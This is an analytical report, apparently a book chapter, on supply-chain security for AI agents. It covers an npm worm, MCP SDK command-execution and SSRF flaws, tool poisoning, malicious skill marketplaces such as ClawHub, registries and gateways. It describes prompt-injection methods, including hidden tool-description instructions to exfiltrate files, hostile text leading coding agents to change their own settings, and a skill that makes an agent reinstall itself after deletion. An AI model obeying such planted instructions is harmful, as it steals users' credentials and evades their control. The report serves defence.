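ChainDrop provides the most precise timeline of a worm's spread and the response to it. The infected version of keyv went live at 9:35 UTC, and the first infected package from another publisher appeared three minutes later. StepSecurity's scanner flagged the releases within minutes, but the first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. It restored keyv to a safe version at about 11:15, 100 minutes after the infected one appeared. The worm was still infecting new packages at 13:20. By 18:10 npm had dealt with all 11 original packages, but at least two packages infected later were still providing an infected version to anyone who requested the latest.

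An hour was too slow to contain a worm that reached a second publisher in three minutes, though it is quick for a registry that needs a person to confirm each case, and far less than the 25 hours for which Cyberhaven's malicious extension was active. GitHub can also do less after an infection than Google can with a bad extension, because it can stop new downloads from npm but can't remove a package from a developer's computer. It also can't cancel the cloud passwords that the worm has already stolen.

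The number of people reached in between is much harder to establish. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) uses a total for an ordinary month that covers all versions of the affected packages, and most of those versions are harmless. At keyv's average download rate, people and build machines would have downloaded it about 1.5 million times in those 100 minutes. But the infected version was 6.0.0, and a project with npm's default range for version 5 would not have accepted it. The infected version of flat-cache, another of the 11, was more dangerous in this respect because its number, 6.1.24, fell within the default range for version 6.

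Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 separate environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its method of storing stolen data. Unit 42 monitors only some machines, so 10 is a minimum, but these numbers suggest that there were far fewer victims than the download counts imply. Each victim could still suffer serious harm, because one build machine may hold the keys to a whole company's systems.

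For attacks in general, the registry usually acts within a day. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and its Python counterpart, including one on LiteLLM, a library for AI gateways. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, though the true median may be longer because the sample contains only documented attacks. Santos-Grueiro also counted 1,654 established npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023. These came from only 33 incidents, or about 50 packages each, which is the correlated failure that critics of a shared layer expect.

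Delaying installation is an effective defence because most malicious releases are removed quickly. A strict one-day delay before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. This works only if somebody finds the malicious code during the delay. Automated scanners flagged ChainDrop without needing victims, but if detection depended on victims, the delay would achieve little once everyone adopted it. Waiting also delays fixes, so GitHub exempts security updates from Dependabot's three-day delay.

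## The same flaws across MCP software

The npm worms spread because intruders put malicious code into packages that many people already used. In MCP software, products from unrelated makers have turned out to contain the same flaw even though no intruder put it there. Some makers built on the same library, while others wrote their own code and left out the same check. Nearly all of their products also feed a language model text that strangers wrote.

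### How the official libraries start a local server

Many MCP servers run on the user's machine, so the host has to start them. The host's settings name a program and its arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`. The host passes these to the MCP SDK, the code library it uses for the protocol, and the SDK starts the program. The host and server then exchange messages over standard input and output (STDIO), a common way for programs on the same machine to exchange text.

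The SDK runs the command named in the settings without first checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. This does little harm when people write their own settings, because they could have run the same command without MCP. It is dangerous when an application accepts settings from other people. Several AI products have a web page for adding MCP servers, and anyone who can fill in the command on that page can run programs on the machine behind it.

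OX Security, a software security company, found this problem in many products. Its April 2026 announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, traces the problem to a design decision in the official SDKs for every supported programming language. The company reported more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

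These figures are not equally reliable. The 150 million counts downloads, which can far exceed the number of users. The 7,000 comes from a scan for servers on public addresses with the STDIO option active, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. That option is dangerous only where an outsider can choose the command, so the scan does not show that an outsider could have taken over all 7,000. The 200,000 is an extrapolation, nearly 29 times the number of servers the researchers found.

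OX has firmer evidence on a smaller scale. Its researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. They also found more than 915 public copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI agents, where a visitor could get a session without logging in and then add a server. OX reported this to LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January 2026 and says they did not directly acknowledge the report until 18 March.

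An outsider's text could reach the SDK in several ways, some of them much less obvious than a web form.

| How an outsider reached the launch command | Products | What the makers did |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page, in some products without logging in | LangFlow, LiteLLM, Bisheng, GPT Researcher and others | LiteLLM and Bisheng issued patches |
| A settings page with a filter that allowed only certain commands | Flowise, Upsonic | Upsonic added a warning |
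| Hostile text that led a coding agent to edit its own settings | Windsurf | OX lists no fix |
| An option missing from the web page but still active on the server | DocsGPT, Letta | Both repaired their own hosted services |

OX Security's April announcement listed ten flaws with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and rated nine of them critical. Three of the ten products had a patch, Upsonic had only a warning, and OX marked the other six as reported. *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, also from OX, adds several cases that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026. One was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers.

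### Whether the library or the developer should check the command

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs themselves. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two ways to do this. Developers could set the allowed commands in advance, so that users could only choose from that list. Or the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands until the developer turned on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. The setting would block nothing once it was on, but the developer would have had to notice the risk.

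OX says Anthropic did not object to it publishing the findings, but replied that the behaviour was "expected", that this way of starting servers was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking untrusted input. Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution", which SecurityWeek described as its only apparent action. The response OX published came from Anthropic, although the company had already given MCP away by then.

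Other maintainers took a similar position. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects their replies. LangChain, which makes a popular library for building AI applications, said that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, a framework for writing MCP servers, said that the specification calls for starting a program in this way. Some makers told OX that they ran the commands in a sandbox, where an attacker could not reach other users' data. OX agreed that this helps but said the attacker could still use the sandbox's computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

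flyingpenguin takes the similar replies as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat. The maintainers may also agree because they are right. Starting the program named in the settings is the whole purpose of this part of the SDK, and most programming languages have a general function that does the same. If a developer passed a stranger's text to that function, few people would call it a flaw in the language.

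Smimite makes a similar case in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, after reviewing the MCP server of CISO Assistant, a program for managing security compliance. Smimite places the fault in hosts that take settings from untrusted sources, and considers it "a little generous" to call this the core of MCP. The server uses FastMCP, one of the projects OX criticises, but it never starts another server, so it cannot have the flaw. OX's statement that anyone building on the SDKs inherits the exposure is therefore too broad.

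OX's own results also weaken the case for a central list of allowed commands. Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists, and OX got around both because the allowed commands could start other programs. Users normally start MCP servers with general-purpose commands like these, so a central list would either have to allow them and stop little, or exclude them and break many working products. To be effective, a list would have to specify the arguments as well as the command, which is practical for one company's product but not for an SDK that has to start servers its maintainers have never heard of.

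The best argument for OX's side is that so many competent developers made the same mistake. A function for connecting to an MCP server doesn't look as dangerous as one for running any command, and OX complains that the SDK gives developers no warning. Products from IBM and a maker of AI gateways have the same weakness as the MCP project's own testing tool, so the library's design is probably part of the cause. The explicit "unsafe" setting seems the better of OX's proposals, because it leaves the responsibility with developers but makes them aware of it. It would require one extra line of code in every host that starts servers legitimately.

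A central fix would have protected users much faster than OX's more than 30 separate disclosures. It would not have protected millions of them "instantly", as OX said, because a program gets a new version of the SDK only when somebody updates it, and the operators who were slow to repair Heartbleed would have been slow here too. The decision not to change the SDK meant that every developer who used it had to learn of the problem and write a check, and Flowise's experience shows that a developer can still get the check wrong.

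OX's advisory still lists Anthropic, LangChain, FastMCP and projects from Amazon and NVIDIA among those that rejected its report. The SDK's maintainers do fix what they accept as a bug. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a flaw that could let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal a user's credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fixed it for every developer who upgraded. The maintainers therefore decide what counts as a bug for everyone who uses the SDK. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the July 2026 specification leaves even more of the enforcement to developers.

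### One unchecked address in five organisations

Many MCP servers have a tool that fetches a web page or calls another service. The agent supplies the address and the server makes the connection. The server often runs inside a company's network, where it can reach systems that outsiders cannot, such as administration pages or, on a rented cloud machine, the service that issues temporary login keys. If the server does not check where an address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server connect to these systems. Security specialists call this flaw server-side request forgery (SSRF).

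Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, reported the flaw to five organisations, all of which had fixed it by October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin says five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved security findings.

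Google's server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, cleaned up some of the text that callers supplied, but it followed redirects without checking where they led. A request that began at a permitted address could therefore end at an internal one. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, assigned by Google. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists 35 affected releases, from version 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google fixed the flaw by adding lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and its advisory credits Mohiuddin.

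JPMorgan's server searches documentation and has two tools that fetch content. According to Mohiuddin, one checked the site's name against a list of allowed sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan's developers had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so they added the flaw themselves. They evidently knew that addresses needed checking, because they had included a check in the first tool.

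Mohiuddin says this confirms a prediction from May that, if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. For Mohiuddin, the same mistake at Google, a bank and a national government was "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The prediction is hard to find in Mohiuddin's writing from that month. The abstract of the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) is about attacks that begin in one agent protocol and continue in another. In *The security problem nobody is talking about*, Mohiuddin (2026) compares MCP with web security in 2003 but does not forecast that unrelated teams will make this mistake.

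Even if the prediction had been clearly recorded, it would have been easy to fulfil. The security company BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% of them open to this flaw, according to CloudSEK, another security company. At that rate, anyone testing 14 unrelated servers would expect to find the flaw in about five. The five cases show that large, well-funded organisations also make this mistake, but not that MCP causes it. Estimating how common it is would require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined.

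### An old web mistake

Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes SSRF as one of two "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has warned web developers about SSRF for years. Akamai researchers found equally familiar mistakes in MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. These included database commands built from unchecked input and servers that did not require a login. On this view, MCP developers are repeating mistakes web developers made 20 years ago, and a different protocol would have had the same bugs.

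The objection is right about the coding error, but MCP makes the error more common and easier to exploit. Fetching pages and calling other services are among the most common things MCP servers do, so a large share of them could contain it. A language model also supplies the address the server contacts. In an ordinary web application, the attacker has to send a request to the vulnerable program. With an agent, the attacker may only need to put text on a page the agent will read, and the agent then makes the request from inside the company.

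These flaws can do much more harm than leaking a web page. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a chain of flaws in the most widely used MCP server for Atlassian's workplace software, which had more than 4 million downloads at the time. An attacker could use the chain, which started with an unchecked address, to run code on a developer's machine. The address came from a request header that the server processed before any tool was involved, so a reviewer who examined only the tools would have missed the problem.

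Unrelated teams probably make this mistake because a tool that checks nothing still works with every ordinary address. Knight and Leveson's programs similarly passed their tests, then failed together on unusual inputs. Standard software adds to the problem: Google's server, for example, is written in Go, whose web client follows redirects by default.

The check is also easy to get wrong. Blocking a few forbidden addresses by name doesn't remove the flaw, because a site's name can lead to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server connects. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), therefore advises developers to check the numerical address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect.

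Some developers may have copied the mistake from shared code rather than made it out of habit. Syed cites public reports of the same flaw in a page-fetching server in the MCP project's own repository, where newcomers look for examples. Copying would not explain the flaw in JPMorgan's server, however, because the code it is known to derive from did not have it.

AI coding agents may keep flawed MCP servers in use for longer. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that these agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in them. A person searching for a server today might see a notice that its maintainers have abandoned it, but a model that learned the server's name before the notice appeared may keep recommending it to every developer who asks.

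Each of the five organisations had to write its own fix, but a company can protect all its servers at once by restricting which addresses they can connect to. Syed and Bishop Fox both recommend doing this at the level of the network or the operating system, as well as repairing the code. If a server has no route to internal systems, a forged request cannot reach them, whoever wrote the server and whether or not anyone has found the flaw. Every company can set its own rules, so this control point does not create a monoculture. The restriction helps less with servers that query an internal database, because they need a route to it.

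### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also exploit MCP without a coding error in the server or the host, because the model reads each tool's description before choosing a tool. A malicious weather server could describe its tool correctly, then add an instruction that the user would not see, telling the model to first read a certain file and include its contents in the request. This attack is called tool poisoning and is a form of prompt injection. The worm that planted a rogue MCP server in coding tools relied on it.

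*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) lists 57 threats to MCP systems and rates tool poisoning as the most serious on the host's side. It also summarises MCPTox, a benchmark of how often tool poisoning works on different models. The benchmark's developers used three attack templates and 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools to generate 1,312 malicious test cases, which they ran on 20 agents. The attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

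Both models are old, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. More than a quarter of the attacks on o1-mini failed, but almost none of these failures can have been refusals. In most cases the agent must have ignored the hidden instruction or made a mistake in carrying it out. That is poor protection, because a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes.

It is unclear how many servers carry poisoned descriptions. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Mohiuddin scanned a sample of public servers in May and found suspicious wording in about 8%. The scanner looks for phrases such as an order to send something before running the tool. Honest descriptions can also contain such phrases, so some of the flagged servers may be harmless.

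### The same attack in different hosts

MCPTox compared models, while Huang and colleagues compared the applications that use them, which they call clients but MCP calls hosts. They tested four types of tool poisoning on seven hosts, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 except Google's Gemini CLI. Results varied by host even when the model was the same. Five hosts did not check a tool's description before giving it to the model, and the MCP specification does not require this check.

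Asking the user for approval was a weaker defence than it appears. Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, showed the user everything the model was about to send to a tool, but the user had to scroll sideways to read it all. In one attack, the stolen credentials were beyond the edge of the window. Cline and Claude's command-line tool displayed tool descriptions when the user set up a server, but the descriptions were harder to see later, when the model acted on them. Users who approve many calls a day also tend to stop reading the requests.

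OX's tests of coding tools found a similar difference between hosts. Hostile text could lead several of them to propose changes to their own MCP settings, and a changed setting could start the attacker's program. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one click from the user first, while Windsurf required none and was the only one to receive a CVE number. The makers of the other tools did not consider this a vulnerability, because the user had allowed the change. OX objected that a user could allow it without knowing what the new settings would do.

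Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment cannot establish this because it varied the host and kept the model almost constant, while MCPTox compared models but not hosts. Determining which matters more would require varying both in one experiment. The results do show that the host matters, which qualifies Gaire and colleagues' warning about malicious prompts that work across implementations. MCP delivers the same description to every host, but the host's maker decides whether to check it, how much of it to show, and what the model may do without the user's approval.

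A company can therefore become safer by changing its host, without giving up MCP or any of its tools. But customers have little information to guide that choice, because every one of these hosts can truthfully advertise MCP support whether or not it checks tool descriptions.

Using several hosts may also provide less diversity than it appears to, because many hosts can run the same model. If a company gives its programmers three coding tools that all run on one model, a sentence that deceives the model could work in all three. Whether it does depends on the hosts' own checks, which most of the hosts tested lacked.

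Better checks of tool descriptions would not cover the text that tools return. Smimite found no way to run an attacker's commands through the CISO Assistant server, but the server would still pass on any text a user had typed into a record, including hidden instructions. Smimite considered labelling such text as user-written, and expects the lasting fix to come from hosts that isolate tool output from the rest of the agent's input. Files such as AGENTS.md and agent skills raise another problem. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in these files, so a host cannot ignore them all and has to decide whose files to trust.

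An automatic check also has to recognise malicious instructions written in ordinary language, which attackers can phrase in many ways. Mohiuddin's scanner relies on a list of phrase patterns in publicly available code, so an attacker can test new wording against it first. A check that uses a language model would be harder to predict, but it could be deceived in the same way as the agent. If all hosts adopted the same checker, they would stop more of the known attacks, but wording that got past it in one host would get past it in all of them.

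## Tool registries and skill marketplaces

A host can check a tool's description only after someone has connected it. Before that, a user or an agent has to find the tool, usually in an online catalogue. MCP servers and agent skills have separate catalogues, many of which accept entries from almost anyone. A listing often shows little more than who published the tool.

### What the catalogues check

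The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 and was still officially in preview in May 2026. It records each server's name, description, version and where to download or connect to it, but not its code. It is designed as a common source for other catalogues, which can copy its records and add their own ratings or exclusions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Companies can build private catalogues in the same way. The group that runs the Registry has ruled out ranking servers or choosing between them for users.

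Before listing a server, the Registry checks that the publisher has a right to the server's name, though this doesn't show that the code is safe. A developer who logs in through GitHub as alice can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A company that wants a name based on its web domain must prove it controls the domain. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains that the package must also contain the server's name, so a stranger can't list someone else's package as their own.

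The Registry also sometimes skipped the check for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It normally looked up the name in the service that stores the image, but it accepted the entry unchecked if that service replied that it was receiving too many requests, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package*. For other types of package, the same reply blocked publication.

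The MCP Registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* sets out these rules and advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers rely on package registries such as npm, and on the catalogues that copy the Registry's records, to look more closely. A server can therefore pass through several catalogues without anyone reading its code if each relies on another to do it.

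GitHub's MCP registry started with a selected list of servers and links each one to its source code. Other directories let anyone list a server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that 6.75% of the links to server files on the directory mcp.so did not work, and that an outsider could have hijacked 111 listings by one method and 98 by another. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 server addresses from the official Registry and Smithery, a large commercial directory, and only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. The sample deliberately included little-used servers, so the failure rate may be lower for the servers people choose.

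Skills, the folders of instructions that agents load for particular tasks, have their own marketplaces. An agent's input always includes the name and description of every installed skill. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a marketplace called skills.sh, which lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Another marketplace, ClawHub, serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. At that time, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there.

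### The ChatGPT plugin store

OpenAI's plugin store, which operated in 2023 and 2024, was much stricter. Each ChatGPT plugin had a manifest that listed the operations it offered and the inputs they took, and ChatGPT could call only those operations. The plugin's code ran on its developer's server, never on the user's machine. OpenAI used automated checks and human reviewers to vet every plugin before listing it.

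*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with its successors. MCP kept the formal list of operations but had no mandatory review, and users often installed servers directly from a source-code site and ran them on their own machines. Skills have fewer safeguards than MCP. Their instructions are free text and can direct the agent to do anything it has access to, and one approval covers every later session, even if the skill's contents change. An author can declare which tools a skill needs, but the standard does not require the agent to enforce that limit. Claude Code uses the declaration when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

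Developers and users gained a lot in return. An MCP server can work in any host that supports the protocol, and a company can connect an internal database without submitting anything to OpenAI for review. Someone who can't program can write a skill that describes a long office procedure. Li and colleagues say the plugins were little used partly because they took technical work to write and were limited in what they could do.

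They rate plugins as protected on every security property the specification fixed. That seems generous, because a developer could change the code on the server after the review, and the plugin's replies still entered the model's input as text. A reviewed plugin could therefore still carry a prompt injection, though it could not run a program on the user's computer.

### Nine of eleven registries

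OX Security submitted a harmless trial entry, standing in for a malicious server, to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. Most of them would therefore list a stranger's server, but because the entry was harmless, the test didn't measure how many would have caught real malware. OX still advises users to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry, so it evidently considers some registries' screening much better than others'.

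A stricter test at listing would not have stopped postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, because its first 15 versions worked properly. A developer with no connection to Postmark had copied the company's own server and published it under the same name. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. The developer deleted it from npm after researchers exposed it, but installed copies kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

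### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. A typical skill posed as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Its instructions had the user first install a "prerequisite" program that stole passwords and keys. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

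Li and colleagues cite a higher count from the security company Antiy, at least 1,184 skills by 5 February. The companies may have counted differently, and some skills may have disappeared between the scans. Antiy traced its total to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 skills. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have greatly slowed the campaign. Removing individual skills was less effective. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that after ClawHub took down a fake version of its own command-line tool on 3 February, a renamed copy gained nearly 100 installations.

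OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill at publication. VirusTotal first compares the skill with previously scanned files, and a language model then reads its instructions and scripts. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because instructions in ordinary language may not match any known malware.

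The new scans missed some old techniques. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc and passed the scan. Another put its malicious command at the start of a file and then added 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers, and in June it added a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA.

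Even so, the marketplace became cleaner. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April, or just under 1%, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. The two teams used different methods, so the true fall may have been larger or smaller. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

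### How much the scanners catch

ClawHub's scanners often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them on 61,990 skills listed in June and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. This is partly because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 206 skills that the registry ultimately judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged suspicious, because it looks for risky instructions more than for known malware. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove a large part of the marketplace, but requiring all three to flag a skill before blocking it would miss most of the malware.

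To test the scanners' accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The labelers judged that 69 needed human review. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of such skills and the worst 22%. This category is broader than malware, and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

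Users were not filling the gap, since 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub also removed public access to its change history and the text of its comments during the study. Outsiders found the faulty eMudhra certificates because the evidence was public, and they will do less of this free checking for registries that publish less.

### Skills that change after listing

A campaign in July 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison of two registries. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied genuine skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with harmless skill files. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The highest-ranked copy was eighth on the site's trending list that day.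 The main instructions looked ordinary, and an agent would open the guide only when it needed to install Paperclip.

The skills stayed up until 2 August, 22 days after they turned malicious. The same attacker also put password-stealing code into two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The difference is large, though this was only one attacker. PyPI has had years to build up a community that watches for malicious code, and scanners for skills also have to interpret instructions spread across several documents.

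The number of victims is unclear. The site's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs, but this total combines installs of several related skills and includes repeat installs by the same user.

An attacker can also turn a skill malicious without changing any of its files. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test skill that sent agents to a web page for further instructions. AIR replaced the page after the skill passed review, and says it reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Li and colleagues report that AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 12% relied on outside instructions that someone else could change.

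### Defences and installed copies

Registries can offer five main defences, but none of the catalogues described here offers all of them.

| Defence | What it prevents | Where it exists now | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | Publishing under another developer's name | The official MCP Registry | A malicious publisher with a similar name |
| Signing | Altering a package after someone has approved it | At least one curated skill catalogue | Malicious code that the signer missed |
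| Fixed versions | Silent changes to a release | Records in the official MCP Registry | Changes on remote servers and linked pages |
| Scanning | Known malware and some risky instructions | ClawHub, at publication and then daily | New wording and oversized files |
| Removal of installed copies | Further harm after a takedown | Not part of the skills standard | Every copy that the user doesn't find |

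Li and colleagues propose a stronger way to fix a skill's version. When the user approves a skill, the agent would store a hash of its files and ask for approval again if the hash changed. This would have revealed the new setup guide to anyone who had installed the clean Paperclip copies and later updated them. It would not have stopped AIR, whose files never changed. Approving every update would also be tedious, so they suggest asking again only after changes large enough to matter.

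Installed copies of a server keep running after the MCP Registry removes it, because the Registry has no connection to users' machines. Removal only marks the Registry's record "deleted", after which other catalogues may drop their own entries. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers can't currently withdraw a server at all. In the Registry's own records, this prevents a repeat of the 2016 left-pad incident, when a developer withdrew a small package from npm and broke the builds of software that depended on it.

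Vercel and GitHub took down the July skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that users have to delete installed copies by hand. It also describes a skill that directed the agent to rewrite its standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if it was deleted.

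Koi's free tool Clawdex compares a user's installed skills with its list of malicious ones. But users have to know about it, and it is a skill on ClawHub, where Koi also found fake security scanners. Host makers are better placed to block malicious skills, because the host loads a skill every time the agent uses it. The host could check a blocklist each time and refuse to load any skill on it, much as Chrome disables a malicious extension.

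### Whether one reviewed registry would be safer

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure version of MCP with a trusted registry that admits only verified tools and agents. A strict review would probably have stopped most of the ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious from the start and closely resembled one another. Koi doubts that people could do such a review, because they can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills.

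Judging by Xiong and Zhang's figures, reviewing new skills would be expensive but possible. Of the 65,175 skills listed in June, publishers had created about 41,000 in March and April, or roughly 680 a day. At 15 minutes per skill, reviews would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Vercel or Microsoft could afford that, but a volunteer project probably couldn't. Reviewing updates as well would take many more people.

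Without those further reviews, a single registry would do little about postmark-mcp or the Paperclip copies, which were harmless when they first appeared. It might help such attackers, because users would have more reason to trust whatever it listed. The Paperclip attacker exploited this kind of trust by including guidance that called skills.sh the "source of truth" for skills. To stop AIR's method, the registry would have to ban skills that take instructions from outside pages. Remote MCP servers have the same weakness, so applying the ban consistently would exclude many useful tools.

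If there were only one registry, its owner would also decide which tools people could use. OpenAI stopped accepting new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut plugins down on 9 April. After that, developers could no longer reach ChatGPT's users through a plugin, however good or safe it was. A registry owner that also sold tools could favour its own, and a rejected competitor would have no other registry to list its tools in.

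The official MCP Registry avoids much of this danger by keeping the record of names separate from the decision to admit a tool. A server that one catalogue rejects can still appear in another. This also helps malicious servers, and an error in the official records can spread to every catalogue that copies them. Even without a single registry for everyone, a company can protect itself by limiting its agents to a private catalogue of versions it has reviewed, but it has to pay for those reviews, including a new one each time it accepts an update.

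## Gateways, and what happens when the gateway fails

A private catalogue limits which tools an agent can connect to, but not what the agent then does with them. A company can check each call by putting a gateway between its agents and their tools. Many gateways also handle calls to language models. A gateway works best if it holds the only keys to these services, because agents then can't bypass it, but this also makes it an attractive target for thieves.

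### One request through a gateway

Suppose an agent in a finance department needs to email an invoice. It sends the request to the gateway with a key that works nowhere else. The gateway uses this key to identify the team or person the agent is working for. It checks whether they may use the email tool and whether they have reached their limit on calls or spending. It may also search the message for card numbers or other private data. If the request passes, the gateway replaces the agent's key with the email service's real one and forwards the request. It then passes the reply back to the agent and records who called which tool, when, and at what cost.

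An agent behind a gateway never holds the real key, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal it. If 50 agents each need 10 services, a company without a gateway may have 500 copies of real keys spread across the agents' settings. With a gateway, the company has 10 real keys in one place and 50 gateway keys that it can cancel one at a time.

### What the headers leave out

The headers that Model Context Protocol added in the July 2026 specification make some of this work easier. For example, a gateway can refuse all calls to `delete_record` from the sales team without opening the messages.

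But the headers name only the tool. A call to `send_email` has the same headers whether the agent is sending an invoice to a customer or the payroll to a stranger. The name is even less informative when one tool does many things, such as a database tool called `run_query` that might read one row or delete a whole table. Header rules are much more useful when developers offer separate tools for reading and deleting.

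| What the gateway reads | A rule it can enforce | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | Only the finance team may call `send_email` | A finance agent sending the payroll to a stranger |
| Arguments | No email to addresses outside the company | Payroll data sent to a colleague who shouldn't have it |
| Results | Remove text that looks like instructions to the agent | Hostile instructions in unfamiliar wording |
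| The sequence of calls | No outside email after an agent has read the payroll | The same data leaving by a route outside the gateway |

Each further step takes more work. To check arguments, the gateway needs rules for every tool's inputs. To check results, it has to detect malicious instructions written in ordinary language, which the scanners for agent skills often fail to do. Even a gateway that inspects everything can't check a call against the user's intent, because the full conversation stays in the host. For example, the user may have asked for an email that sends the payroll to an outside accountant.

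### What the new specification leaves to servers and hosts

Kale argues that removing sessions from the specification creates more work for everyone else. The gateway now has to check every call, instead of checking once at the start of a session.

The server also has more to do when an agent builds something over several calls, such as a report. The server could once keep the unfinished report in the session. Now it returns a handle, a string that works like a reference number, and the model includes the handle in its next call. Because the handle passes through the model's input, hostile text could trick the agent into revealing it. The server therefore needs to check that the handle belongs to the caller, or an attacker who has it can open the report. A gateway can't easily make this check because it doesn't normally keep track of which handles each server has given to whom.

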